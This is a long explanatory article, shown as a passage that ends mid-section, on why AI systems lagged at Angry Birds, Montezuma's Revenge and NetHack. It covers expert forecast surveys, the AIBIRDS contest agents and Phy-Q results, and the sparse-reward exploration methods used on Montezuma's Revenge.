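# Games where AI progress lagged predictions: Angry Birds, Montezuma's Revenge and NetHack

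## What experts predicted about these games

Computer programs stayed weak at the video games Angry Birds, Montezuma's Revenge and NetHack while programs for other games overtook people. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers built systems that beat professionals at Go, poker and StarCraft II. In those years, people still beat programs at Angry Birds, and most learning programs scored little or nothing on Montezuma's Revenge. At a NetHack contest in 2021, programs with handwritten rules beat programs that had learned to play.

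AI may have "lagged" at these games in either of two senses. Experts may have predicted that machines would reach some level of play by a certain date, and machines missed it. Or progress at a game may have been slower than in game AI generally, whether or not anyone had made a forecast. A game can lag in one sense and not the other, so it matters what experts predicted and what question they were answering.

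### The games and the programs that play them

The Finnish company Rovio released Angry Birds for phones in 2009. The player uses a slingshot to launch birds at towers of wood, ice and stone that shelter green pigs, and clears the level by destroying every pig before the birds run out. Choosing a good shot requires predicting how falling blocks will affect the blocks around them. Researchers hold a yearly Angry Birds competition for programs at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), along with a match between programs and people.

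Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 platform game that AI researchers know mostly from its Atari 2600 version. An explorer moves through the rooms of an underground temple, climbs ladders, jumps over a rolling skull and picks up keys that open doors. The player scores no points until the explorer reaches a key, which takes a long series of correct moves, and most mistakes on the way are fatal.

Volunteers have developed NetHack since 1987. The player guides one adventurer, drawn as a text symbol, down through dozens of dungeon levels full of monsters and objects. An algorithm generates a new dungeon for each game, so players can't memorise a map. Death is permanent. To win, the adventurer has to retrieve the Amulet of Yendor and offer it to their god. Players call this ascension, and most of them never manage it.

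Many of the famous programs for such games use reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to earn more reward, such as game points. One example is the deep Q-network, which the London laboratory DeepMind trained on Atari games. Its neural network takes the screen as input and estimates how many points each possible move will lead to in the long run. The agent usually plays the move with the highest estimate and occasionally plays a random one. After each move, the training procedure adjusts that move's estimate slightly towards the points the agent scored plus the network's own estimate for the next screen. The estimates improve over millions of moves, provided that the agent scores some points to learn from.

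A neural agent here means a player that chooses its actions using a trained neural network. A symbolic bot chooses them using explicit rules, search and planning that a programmer wrote as code, such as a rule to drink a healing potion when health falls below a third. Language-model agents, which arrived later, use a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) to read the state of the game and choose actions. The model may also write and run its own code.

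### The 2016 survey

The best record of what experts expected comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Its researchers Katja Grace and John Salvatier ran a survey with three colleagues in May and June 2016. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The organisers did not select researchers for knowledge of games.

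The questionnaire is now best known for its questions about human-level AI. It also included 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to composing a hit song, and each respondent received four of them at random. Five of the tasks involved playing video games well.

The respondents estimated when each task would become "feasible", not when a machine would first do it. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), they were to count a task as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it" in under a year. The instruction ends, "Ignore the question of whether they would choose to."

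This clause matters for games because there is little money in beating people at Angry Birds, so a laboratory that could do it might never bother. The task would then be feasible without any public sign of it. Under a strict reading, repeated human victories in a contest therefore do not refute a forecast of feasibility. The clause also gives every date up to a year of slack, since a task that becomes feasible in June 2022 might not produce a working program until June 2023. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) used a more practical reading, counting a forecast as true if a laboratory had publicly done the task within a year of the forecast date. That is probably the best anyone can do from outside the laboratories, though it makes the result depend on their interest as well as their ability.

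Each respondent saw one of two versions of the timing question. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents estimated how many years it would take for the probability of AI achieving the task to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years version, they estimated the probability of AI achieving it within 10, 20 and 50 years. Logically, answers to both versions are points on the same curve of probability over time.

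The game tasks are quite demanding as worded. The Angry Birds task is to play new levels "better than the best human players", which a note says is the goal of the IJCAI competition. The StarCraft task is to "beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time", with only a video of the screen as input. This rules out programs that read unit positions directly from the game's software.

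Two tasks concern Atari games. One is to "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". Game-specific knowledge means facts about one game that the player receives in advance instead of learning them from play. The other task is to beat human novices at half of the Atari games after 20 minutes of training play, also without game-specific knowledge. The organisers told respondents that the original deep Q-network already outperformed professional testers on 47% of the games, but only after hundreds of hours of play. In the last task, a program has to play a randomly selected computer game, possibly a hard one, about as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes of game time. It may have trained on other games beforehand.

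The table below converts the answers to calendar years by adding them to the year of the survey. The first three date columns show the median (middle) forecasts from the fixed-probabilities version of the question. The next column shows the 2017 paper's 50% dates, which combine both versions. The last column comes from a 2022 repeat of the survey.

| Task | 10% chance (2016) | 50% chance (2016) | 90% chance (2016) | 50% chance, versions combined (2016) | 50% chance (2022) |
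|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds: beat the best people on new levels | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2019 | 2024 |
| StarCraft II: beat the best people from video of the screen | 2018 | 2021 | 2026 | 2022 | 2025 |
| All Atari games: beat professional testers without game-specific knowledge | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 | 2025 | 2027 |
| Half of Atari games: beat novices after 20 minutes of training | 2018 | 2021 | 2026 | 2023 | 2027 |
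| Random new game: match a novice after ten minutes | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 | 2028 | 2032 |

### How firm the dates are

The combined dates differ from the plain medians because of the way Grace and colleagues merged the answers. Each respondent supplied three points, each pairing a year with a probability. Through these points the authors fitted a smooth curve, the cumulative gamma distribution, which rises from 0 towards 100% and whose form depends on two numbers, a shape and a scale. They then averaged the curves. If F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that the task is feasible within t years, and so on up to Fₙ(t), the group's forecast is

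F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n,

and the published date is the t at which F(t) reaches 50%.

For Angry Birds this gives three years, one year less than the plain median of four. The fixed-years answers may well explain the difference. Their median probability for Angry Birds was 90% at ten years, the earliest period those respondents were asked about. Most of them must therefore have expected the probability to reach 50% within the first decade, but they weren't asked when, so the date is estimated from the fitted curve. The four-year figure is easier to trust because it comes directly from respondents' answers.

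Answers to the two versions were fairly similar for Angry Birds and the full set of Atari games, but differed for the other tasks. People who saw the fixed-probabilities version put a 90% chance on half of the Atari games within ten years, while those who saw the fixed-years version put it at 40%. The figures for the two versions were 90% and 70% for StarCraft, and 50% and 25% for the random new game. Grace (2017) concluded that such guesses are not very reliable but are better than nothing.

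She also described Angry Birds as the task that respondents rated easiest, with a 90% chance within six years or within ten, depending on the version. That is right for the fixed-years answers and the combined dates. But in the fixed-probabilities medians, winning the World Series of Poker comes slightly sooner at every probability level, at one, three and five and a half years, compared with two, four and six for Angry Birds. So the researchers saw the two games as about equally close. In July 2019 Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top professionals at poker, almost exactly on the median date.

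Each date in the survey comes from far fewer people than the 352 experts that retellings tend to cite. Only 39 people answered the Angry Birds question, and the organisers split them between two versions, so the 2020 and 2022 dates are each based on about twenty answers. StarCraft had 24 respondents, or about a dozen per version. A median from so few people can easily shift by a year or two with different respondents, which is one reason not to read much into a near miss.

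Some of the figures have also been repeated with small errors. Scott Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the 50% dates from the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and most readers have probably seen them in his table. His dates from the 2016 survey for Angry Birds (2020), both Atari tasks and the random new game match the data that AI Impacts published. But he gives 2020 for StarCraft, while a median of five years from 2016 gives 2021. The 2022 column in the table above relies on Alexander's reading of the later survey, so a single year there may be wrong too.

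### The later surveys

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts ran the survey again with authors from the same two conferences. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), almost all the questions were identical, so the two sets of dates are comparable. There were 738 respondents. Alexander puts the response rate at 17% and counts 45 people who had also taken part in 2016. The even-odds date for Angry Birds was now 2024, four years later than in the 2016 survey.

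A third survey, by a different team, came between these two. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers from the 2018 conferences, most of them in the autumn of 2019, and used 296 responses. It asked when a laboratory would achieve each milestone and make the result public, rather than when the milestone would be feasible. Anyone can check such a forecast against events, while feasibility is open to argument. The dates are not directly comparable with those of 2016, because a public achievement can come years after it becomes feasible.

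Respondents to the 2019 survey gave AI an even chance of reaching the Angry Birds milestone by late 2022. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the 2016 answers with their own method and got a date of mid-2020. The stricter wording of the 2019 question could explain some of this delay of about two years, but for 13 of the 18 milestones compared, the forecast dates moved earlier despite the harder test. Measured from the date of each survey, respondents put the even chance for Angry Birds roughly four years away in 2016, three years away in 2019 and two years away in 2022.

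The same paper shows how much a predicted date can depend on the way respondents' answers are combined. Grace's team averaged all respondents' probabilities for each year. Zhang and colleagues instead drew a single curve from the median of the respondents' shape parameters and the median of their scale parameters. The choice of method hardly changes the date for Angry Birds, but for the full set of Atari games, the 2016 answers reach an even chance in about 2025 by the first method and in late 2033 by the second. The 2019 respondents predicted 2024 for the Atari milestone. Within months, DeepMind announced Agent57, a neural agent that Zhang and colleagues count as having met it in March 2020, though Alexander's table still lists the task as unmet.

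The largest survey in the series followed in October 2023, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues and about 250 estimates for each task. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues went back to asking when each task would be feasible, and kept all 32 original tasks, including any that a machine might already have done. An earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), lists the six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years, including wiring a new house and solving a famous open problem in mathematics. None of the six is a game, so respondents still thought each of the five game tasks, including Angry Birds, was more likely than not to be feasible by 2033.

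### Which games missed a forecast

AI progress on Angry Birds clearly fell behind the forecast. Respondents who saw the fixed-probabilities version gave a median of six years for a 90% chance, or mid-2022, and Alexander noted in 2023 that people were still ahead. He found no other task among the 32 that had overrun its 90% date. One such miss is weak evidence against the whole panel, because a forecaster who says 90% should be wrong one time in ten, and only three tasks had reached their 90% dates by the end of 2022: poker, Angry Birds and an image-sorting task. The miss is much stronger evidence about Angry Birds itself, because respondents had ranked the game among the two or three easiest items on the list.

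The experts' forecasts look better in the fixed-years version. The median respondent gave Angry Birds a 90% chance within ten years, so by the middle of 2026, and the feasibility clause extends the deadline for a working program to the middle of 2027. This is a weak defence of the panel, because the same people gave no hint that they expected the game to need the whole decade, and the even-odds date of 2020 passed without success. The forecast may even have helped the programs a little. According to *Atari early*, a later post from the survey's organisers, the contest's website cites the survey as pressure to do better.

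AI Impacts' surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 include no separate forecast for Montezuma's Revenge. They cover it only as part of a milestone that requires a program to beat professional testers on every Atari game, and the organisers gave respondents Frostbite as the example of a difficult game. Because a program that meets this milestone has beaten the testers on Montezuma's Revenge, a consistent respondent who gave the milestone an even chance by 2026 must have given Montezuma's Revenge at least an even chance by then, though the survey cannot show how much higher. If Agent57 did meet the milestone in 2020, machines mastered Montezuma's Revenge years before the only expert date that covers it. The game still lagged behind easier Atari games, which programs had mastered by 2015, and was one of the last on the console to be mastered.

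NetHack does not appear in those three surveys. The closest item is the random new game, which could turn out to be NetHack, but the standard there is a beginner's play after ten minutes, and a NetHack beginner usually dies within the first few levels. A forecast for that item is not a prediction of when a program would win NetHack. People who call NetHack a game where AI fell behind are comparing it with Go or StarCraft, or with the progress that seemed likely from reinforcement learning around 2020, rather than with a predicted date that AI missed.

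Five explanations of these delays are in circulation, and they do not exclude one another:

- Programs could not predict the physical consequences of an action, such as where the blocks of an Angry Birds tower will land.
- Rewards were sparse, arriving only after many correct actions, so that an agent starting out on Montezuma's Revenge had almost no signal to learn from.
- Learned agents lacked knowledge of the game that a programmer could simply write down, and at NetHack this favoured the symbolic bots.
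- Few well-funded groups tried very hard, because little money or prestige hung on the result.
- The forecasts were poor to begin with, or the people who graded them applied the wrong test.

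## Angry Birds: the explanation that machines could not predict physical consequences

The organisers of the Angry Birds contest say people kept winning because a player needs some idea of what a shot will do before taking it, and programs couldn't work that out. Jochen Renz of the Australian National University, who organised the first contest in 2012, said that chess is clearly defined, but "in Angry Birds you have no idea what will happen", as The Leader reported in *In the wild world of Angry Birds man triumphs over machine*.

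*AIBIRDS* (Renz, 2015) gave the argument in more detail by comparing Angry Birds with chess. The rules of chess determine the position after each move, so a program can look many moves ahead. In Angry Birds, the position after a shot depends on gravity and on the mass, friction and density of every block the bird disturbs. The game's code contains these values, and a program that had them could compute the result of any shot perfectly. Competitors' programs receive only screenshots, the same information a human player has, and must estimate the rest. Renz argued that a program has to predict single shots before it can start to plan a series of them.

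The range of possible shots makes this harder. A player chooses where to release the bird and, for most kinds of bird, when to tap the screen to trigger a special power, such as the yellow bird's burst of speed or the blue bird's split into three. Both choices are practically continuous. The organisers also use new levels each year, so memorised solutions don't help.

The organisers were struck by how easy people find all this. According to *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (Stephenson, Renz and colleagues, 2018), a child can learn the game within a few minutes because people are naturally good at judging by sight what a push or a fall will lead to. Robots need the same ability to work safely among people, which is the main reason the organisers thought a phone game was worth a yearly contest.

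### The rules of the contest

Each program in the AIBIRDS contest runs on its own computer with no internet connection and exchanges messages with a server that runs the real game in a web browser. The program can request a screenshot, send a shot or switch levels. Every team receives starter software with a vision module, which outlines and labels the objects in a screenshot, and a trajectory module, which calculates where to release a bird so that it hits a chosen point. The software also includes a sample program, the "naive agent", which fires at a randomly chosen pig.

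Each round of the 2017 competition had eight unseen levels and lasted 30 minutes. Programs could play the levels in any order and repeat them. Only cleared levels counted, and the server kept each program's best score on each level. Programs earned points for damage and for unused birds. The lowest scorers were eliminated after each round until two programs remained for the final.

The time limits have varied a little. In the 2013 qualifying round, programs had 40 minutes for about ten levels, according to The Daily Cardinal's *UW students train computers to play Angry Birds* (2013). Time is always short because the program has to wait for the debris to settle after each bird. Wolter, Haase and Kirsch (2023), in *AI Birds*, estimate that a typical final, with eight levels in 20 minutes, allows two to five tries at each level. Their agent, BamBirds, has won the contest three times.

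After the main contest, the best programs play against people. In 2017 the four semi-finalists and 45 human volunteers each had ten minutes to play four new levels, and the highest total score won. The volunteers came from the audience of the conference that hosted the contest and were not selected for skill, though some may have been keen players. Beating them is therefore easier than beating the best human players, which was the 2016 survey's standard.

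### How an agent chooses a shot

BamBirds, a symbolic bot from the University of Bamberg in Germany, is a good example of how the stronger entries work. Wolter and colleagues describe roughly these steps:

1. The vision module turns the screenshot into a list of outlines labelled as ice, wood, stone, pig and so on. The program works out the scale of the scene from the slingshot, which is the same size in every level. If it misjudges the slingshot's position by more than a few pixels, the bird may simply drop off.
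2. From the outlines, the program derives facts about the structure, such as that one ice block supports another or that a tower protects a certain pig.
3. Handwritten rules use these facts to propose shots. One rule states that if a bird destroys a supporting block, whatever rests on it will fall. If a pig is underneath, the support is a promising target.
4. The program estimates each shot's chance of success. A clear line to a pig gets full confidence, and a rebound off a wall gets little. Formulas fitted to recorded games estimate whether a bird will break through a block or topple a tower. The program marks a shot down if a later bird would suit the target better.
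5. It fires one of the best candidates, watches the result and uses the bird's actual path to correct its estimates of the scale and the slingshot's position. If the level fails, it looks for a different series of shots on the next try.

In step 4, BamBirds estimates whether a tower will fall, but doesn't simulate where the pieces will end up. Wolter and colleagues illustrate the problem with a level in which two wooden pillars stand in front of a pig. The player gets a blue bird, then a yellow one. The yellow bird can break through both pillars and hit the pig. The blue bird can break only one, which brings down a pile of stones and makes the level impossible. The solution is to waste the blue bird. BamBirds can't foresee the collapse, so it has to lose the level before it tries something else.

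Even with good predictions, a program would have a great many shots to compare. Suppose, for illustration, that it considers 60 launch angles and 10 tap times. This gives 600 possible shots for each bird, and for a level with four birds the number of sequences is

600 × 600 × 600 × 600 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹¹.

At a thousand simulated shots a second, checking them all would take about four years. Sixty angles is also a fairly coarse choice. In *Deep Q-Network for Angry Birds*, Nikonova and Gemrot (2019) gave their program 91 angles, one for each degree from 0 to 90. They often saw it score little at 49 degrees and then finish the same level with a record score at 50.

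Still, the number of possible sequences can't be the main difficulty. The first four moves in Go allow about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ sequences, and a game lasts a couple of hundred moves, yet DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's best players. AlphaGo could calculate exactly how the board would look after any move, whereas an Angry Birds program can mispredict any shot, and the errors accumulate. If it predicts each shot correctly 80% of the time, it predicts all four shots of a plan correctly only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). This helps explain why most entrants only looked for a good shot with the current bird.

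### Results from 2012 onwards

In the first contest, held in Sydney in 2012, people beat the programs, which teams had five weeks to write. The table gives the results for the next five years, taken from reports by Renz and by Stephenson and colleagues.

| Year | Winning agent and its method | Result against people |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | An agent that switched between several strategies | Half of the people beat the best agent |
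| 2014 | Datalab (Czech Republic): four strategies, aimed at pigs, buildings, dynamite or round blocks | A third of the people beat the best agent |
| 2015 | Datalab | The winning agent ranked in the top eighth |
| 2016 | BamBirds (Germany): handwritten strategies, with a preference for those likely to do most damage | The winning agent ranked in the top eighth |
| 2017 | Eagle's Wing (Canada): five strategies, with a learned estimate of which suited the level | 44 of 45 people beat all four agents |

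Up to 2016, the agents were catching up quickly, so a researcher who answered the 2016 survey and knew the contest's record had reason to expect machines to be ahead within a few years. In 2017, the agents did far worse. Sebastian Rudolph of Dresden scored 178,290 points and, according to TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference*, saved "the honour of mankind". The best agent, PlanA+ from South Korea, solved three of the four levels and scored 73,540. Eagle's Wing, which had just won the main contest, solved two and scored 43,830.

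Stephenson and colleagues explain that they made the levels for the human round much more complex that year; the agents had not got worse. A level from the main contest shows the kind of puzzle agents found hard. The player has to knock away wooden supports with the first bird so that heavy stones fall and leave a pig exposed to the second. People see this easily, the organisers write, but none of the ten agents solved it, because most shot straight at whatever looked important.

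This makes the yearly results an uneven measure of progress. The agents rose to the top eighth on conventional levels, then fell in 2017 because the levels required more foresight. The organisers also proposed that future contests include levels designed to be hard for agents and easy for people. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out what agents lack, but it also means the contest can get harder as the agents improve.

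Results on older levels suggest that conventional levels require little foresight. The organisers ran all ten 2017 agents on 42 levels from the original game, which teams could practise on beforehand. The naive agent, which just shoots at randomly chosen pigs, outscored six of the ten, including BamBirds, the 2016 champion, and IHSEV, which finished second in both 2016 and 2017.

Eagle's Wing won again in 2018. BamBirds came second, and its team expected the coming match against the best human player to be "even tougher", according to the University of Bamberg's *BamBirds Flying High*. The organisers were more hopeful in July 2019, when *AI meets Angry Birds* (Renz, Ge and colleagues, 2019) asked whether AI could overtake people that year. BamBirds won that summer's competition, but the University of Bamberg's *BamBirds win AI Birds Challenge* says that it "will still take some time to win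 against human champions".

The best-documented recent human victory in the contest was in 2017. The Bamberg team's remark, which includes no scores, implies that people were still ahead in 2019. The agents kept playing one another after that, and the 2021 results showed no clear improvement in BamBirds after two years of work. A copy of the 2019 version, adjusted to explore more, lost to the newer version in the round before the final, then beat it in the final by 257,330 points to 168,290. Wolter and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they did not expect any agent to approach human performance soon.

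### Why neural agents did badly

Nearly all the successful agents were symbolic bots. The blog post *Angry AI Birds* (2022) quotes the organisers as stating that "no deep learning based agent has yet entered the semi-final round". Deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo and the deep Q-network, is the training of neural networks with many layers.

AngryBNU, from Beijing Normal University, was one of two agents that first brought reinforcement learning to the contest in 2017. It scored nearly as much as the naive agent on the familiar levels but nothing on the new ones. Stephenson and colleagues concluded that it had overfitted, meaning it had learned the practice levels so closely that its skill didn't carry over to others.

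Nikonova and Gemrot had somewhat more success with a deep Q-network like the one DeepMind trained on Atari games. They trained it on about 115,000 screenshots from 21 levels of the original game, then compared it with four people on the same levels. The agent had one try at each level and scored 1,007,189 points in total. The people could replay the levels for as long as they liked and scored 983,840, 1,019,190, 1,152,830 and 1,191,660.

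The agent lost to three of the four people, but it would have beaten a second person if it had not failed one level and scored nothing there. Its average on the other levels, about 50,000 points, would have been enough. But it had trained on all of these levels, so they did not test whether it could handle a new structure. When tested on ten levels it had not seen, it failed most of them. In the 2018 contest, under the name DQ-Birds, it solved three of eight levels and came sixth of nine in the quarter-finals, the best result for a neural agent up to that time.

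A deep Q-network of this kind never predicts where the blocks will land. It learns which launch angles scored well in similar images, so it fails when a level looks familiar but behaves differently. That fits the organisers' explanation, but the agents may also have had too little practice. Rovio's game runs in real time and its code isn't public, so a team couldn't speed it up or generate thousands of levels. A second neural agent in 2018, MYTBirds, trained on more than 100 levels in an imitation of the game with slightly different physics. It solved only one of eight levels in the contest. AlphaGo, by contrast, could practise against itself on an exact copy of Go.

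### The Phy-Q tests

Researchers at Renz's university, including Renz, built a test that removes some of these obstacles. *Phy-Q as a Measure for Physical Reasoning Intelligence* (Xue, Pinto and colleagues, 2021) describes the test, which uses an imitation of Angry Birds that runs up to 50 times faster than normal. The researchers chose 15 physical situations, such as rolling, falling, bouncing and clearing a path, and designed 75 level templates around them. They generated 100 levels from each template by moving the objects and adding distractions, making 7,500 levels in total.

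The levels require little precision. A player who understands what has to happen, for example that a round block must roll down a ramp into the pig, can solve the level by hitting the right object anywhere. Both people and agents had help aiming. Failures therefore mostly reflect poor choices of target, although people sometimes missed too.

In the easier of Xue and colleagues' two tests, a neural agent trained on 80 levels from a template and then played the other 20. Networks that received a list of objects passed about 33% of these levels, and networks that received screenshots passed about 24%. Three former contest champions, all symbolic bots, passed only 14% or 15%. In the harder test, the neural agents trained on some of the templates for a situation and then played others. Their pass rates fell to between 9% and 14%, and the former champions passed nearly twice as many levels as the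 neural agents. The networks had apparently learned the layouts they trained on rather than the physical rule behind them.

The human volunteers, who were not experienced players, solved almost every level within five attempts. They needed 1.86 attempts on average and thought for about 24 seconds per level.

To put everyone on one scale, the researchers defined a Phy-Q score, modelled on IQ. They left out the two situations that a player can solve by shooting straight at the pig, which leaves 13. For each situation m, they took the difference between the agent's pass rate Pₘ and the average human pass rate Hₘ, and divided it by the standard deviation σₘ, a measure of how much people's pass rates varied. They then averaged the results:

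Z = (1/13) × Σ (Pₘ − Hₘ) / σₘ

Phy-Q = 100 + 100 × Z / |Z of an agent that shoots at random|

An average person scores 100, and random shooting scores 0. The best agent, BamBirds, scored 14. Eagle's Wing scored 12, Datalab scored 7, and a simple bot that always fires at the pigs scored −2. Two of the neural agents scored slightly higher than Datalab.

A score of 14 puts BamBirds about six standard deviations below the average person. This overstates how badly it did, because nearly all the volunteers did well, which made the standard deviation small. Still, the best agent passed only roughly 11% of the levels over the 13 situations. The same bots also struggled on levels from the 2021 contest, where BamBirds passed 27%, Eagle's Wing and Datalab 20%, and the pig-shooting bot none.

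These results support the organisers' explanation, with a qualification. Agents failed even where a rough idea of the consequences was enough, so their problem was more basic than a lack of exact physics. But the symbolic bots did best in situations their programmers had anticipated, where a written rule could stand in for a prediction. Datalab and Eagle's Wing had a rule about round objects, and they led on the rolling levels. BamBirds had a rule about blocks that protect pigs, and it led on the levels that involved falling objects and clearing paths.

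The test is less conclusive about neural networks in general. From the paper's description, each network seems to have practised for at most about 1,600 plays per template in the easier test, far less practice than the millions of moves that Atari agents train on. A laboratory with more computing power might have got further. The outside review *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) describes Phy-Q as a comparatively simple setting for reinforcement learning, because a level takes only a few actions. The agent soon finds out whether it has won, so delayed reward, the difficulty in Montezuma's Revenge, can't explain much of the failure here.

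### Whether a simulator would have been enough

One objection to the organisers' explanation is that computers routinely predict how blocks fall, and the game itself does so for every shot. The programs in the contest couldn't because the rules didn't allow them access to the game's simulator. On this view, the contest showed how hard it is to reconstruct the physics from screenshots, which is a narrower claim than that machines can't predict physical consequences.

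The record of IHSEV, an agent from Brest in France, gives some idea of how much a simulator helps. Its makers built a simulator with Box2D, a free physics engine that the real game also uses. IHSEV copies each level into the simulator, tries many angles and tap times in parallel, and fires the shot that destroys the most pigs in simulation. Because the makers didn't know the game's exact settings, the simulator is only approximate, and Stephenson and colleagues report that its predictions were sometimes very wrong.

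Wolter and colleagues think this method breaks down on complex levels, where a small error at the start can change the whole collapse. They cite the 2016 contest, in which IHSEV beat BamBirds by 470,940 points to 280,390 in the quarter-finals and by 562,820 to 406,200 in the semi-finals. IHSEV then lost the final, which had harder levels, by 288,720 to 451,250. In 2017, IHSEV had the highest score in the quarter-finals and semi-finals but lost the final to Eagle's Wing.

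Two lost finals are weak evidence against simulation. IHSEV's total score over the three knock-out rounds was higher than the eventual champion's in both years, by about 1.32 million points to 1.14 million in 2016 and by about 953,000 to 882,000 in 2017. Its rough, home-made simulator was thus at least as good as the best sets of handwritten rules, and an exact one would surely have been better. An exact simulator would also have made longer plans practical. If simple rules cut the 600 possible shots for each bird to the 20 most promising, four birds allow 160,000 sequences, which a program that simulates a thousand shots a second could check in under three minutes. Renz himself accepts that a program with all the game's settings could succeed by simulating well-chosen actions.

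Better prediction might not be enough for an agent to beat people. A simulator takes time to run, and an analysis of the 2016 entries, which Stephenson and colleagues cite, found that slower agents tended to score lower. Xue and colleagues also cite research in which more accurate predictions did not necessarily lead to better choices of action. But neither point shows that an agent with a fast and exact copy of the game would lose to people.

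The best argument for denying programs the game's simulator is that people don't have it either. They look at the same picture, form a rough expectation and usually get close enough. A robot in a kitchen doesn't know the friction of every plate either. The rule is therefore fair for a test of physical judgment, but it makes Angry Birds a poor comparison with Go, where the winning programs had a perfect model of the game.

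Wolter and colleagues blame the agents' failures partly on their inability to work out why a shot missed, which is a separate problem from prediction. A person who misses usually has an idea why and changes the plan. BamBirds can reject a series of shots that failed, but it can't tell whether the plan was bad or the aim was slightly off. In one experiment, it had five minutes for each of 131 contest levels. It failed 32 when it saved its riskiest shots until it had no other plans left, and 36 when it considered them from the start. The researchers take this as a sign that agents should adapt more as they play. A difference of four levels is too small to be strong evidence, although the Phy-Q volunteers also did well without perfect foresight, often needing a second attempt.

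### A test of language models in 2025

*DeepPHY*, a set of physical-reasoning tests published in August 2025, offers a more recent comparison between people and vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. The tests include Angry Birds, where the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on 41.18% of the levels and non-experts succeeded on 64.71%. These figures equal 7/17 and 11/17, which suggests that the test used 17 levels or a small multiple of that, so the gap may be only a handful of levels.

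The models' failures fit the organisers' explanation well. According to *DeepPHY*, the models could handle simple trajectories, and their main weakness was predicting how one collapse would set off another. When they cleared a level, they often got a respectable score.

But Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since, so its result doesn't show that a model from 2026 would lose to people. The contest results, most of them from before 2020, are even weaker evidence of that. A current model that can write and run code might also build its own simulator, as IHSEV's makers did by hand, and correct the settings after each shot.

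## Montezuma's Revenge: the explanation that rewards were too rare to learn from

Programs for Montezuma's Revenge had the exact simulator that the Angry Birds bots lacked. Researchers run Atari games in an emulator, software that imitates the console. An agent can practise there for the equivalent of years, and a planning program can test exactly what a move leads to. The emulator helped surprisingly little. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that UCT, a standard planning method that looks ahead by sampling many possible continuations, scored 0 points even when it could plan in the emulator.

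The usual explanation for slow progress on Montezuma's Revenge is that its rewards are too sparse. Researchers call it a hard-exploration game, meaning that random or greedy play almost never reaches the first reward, or is misled by it. If this explanation is right, agents should begin to learn when given another reason to explore, and several groups tested this between 2016 and 2020.

### The first room

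The explorer starts high up in the first room and has to reach a key on another ledge. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* describes the route as going down a rope to the floor, over a skull that the explorer must jump, and up a ladder to the key.

As a formula, the target for a deep Q-network's estimates is:

target = r + γ × (the highest estimate for the next screen)

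Here r is the number of points the action just scored, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count for less. Until the explorer touches the key, r is always 0, so if the estimates start near 0, every target is also near 0. Training then gives the network no basis for rating the ladder above a fatal fall, because neither has scored any points. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues noted in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) that most published agents averaged close to zero and never saw most of the first level's 24 rooms.

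A simplified calculation shows how bad the odds could be. An Atari joystick allows 18 actions: nine positions of the stick, each with or without the button. Suppose that reaching the key takes ten choices and only one action is right each time. Random play then succeeds once in

18¹⁰ ≈ 3.6 × 10¹² tries.

The real odds are much better. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a random player finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. The simplified version underestimates the odds because several actions often have the same effect, and the explorer can follow the route in many slightly different ways.

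The original deep Q-network trained on 200 million frames of each game. If it chose an action every four frames, as is usual, it made 50 million choices. A random player would have found the key perhaps 100 to 250 times in that many choices, so rewards were extremely rare but not absent. Burda and colleagues write that the early failures were "not necessarily a failure of exploration". Later agents with more practice reliably scored about 2,500 points without any special exploration method.

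Ecoffet and colleagues report that agents of this kind then got stuck, scoring 2,500 or less even after as many as 22 billion frames and never finishing the first level. Rare rewards are a bigger problem after the first room because the odds multiply. If random play got through a room once in a thousand tries, it would get through two in a row once in a million tries and four in a row once in a trillion.

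The rewards can also mislead a greedy player. The first level has four keys and six doors. Each key opens any door but can be used only once, and the last room is behind two doors. Opening a door earns points immediately, so an agent that takes every reward as it comes runs out of keys before the end. To finish the level, it has to leave two easier doors shut.

### Bonuses for rarely seen screens

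One remedy is to reward the agent for exploring. A count-based bonus is a small extra reward for reaching a situation the agent has seldom met. In a simple game with few positions, the training program can count the visits N(x) to each position x and give a bonus proportional to 1/√N(x), so the bonus for the fourth visit is half the bonus for the first.

This doesn't work directly on Atari, where an agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice and almost every count would be zero. Bellemare and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, replaced the count with an estimate that they called a pseudo-count. It relies on a statistical model that judges how probable a screen is, given all the screens so far:

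1. When the agent reaches screen x, the model gives it a probability ρ.
2. The model learns from the screen and gives it a new, higher probability ρ′.
3. The program calculates the pseudo-count N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).
4. The agent receives a bonus of 0.05 / √(N̂ + 0.01), in addition to any points.

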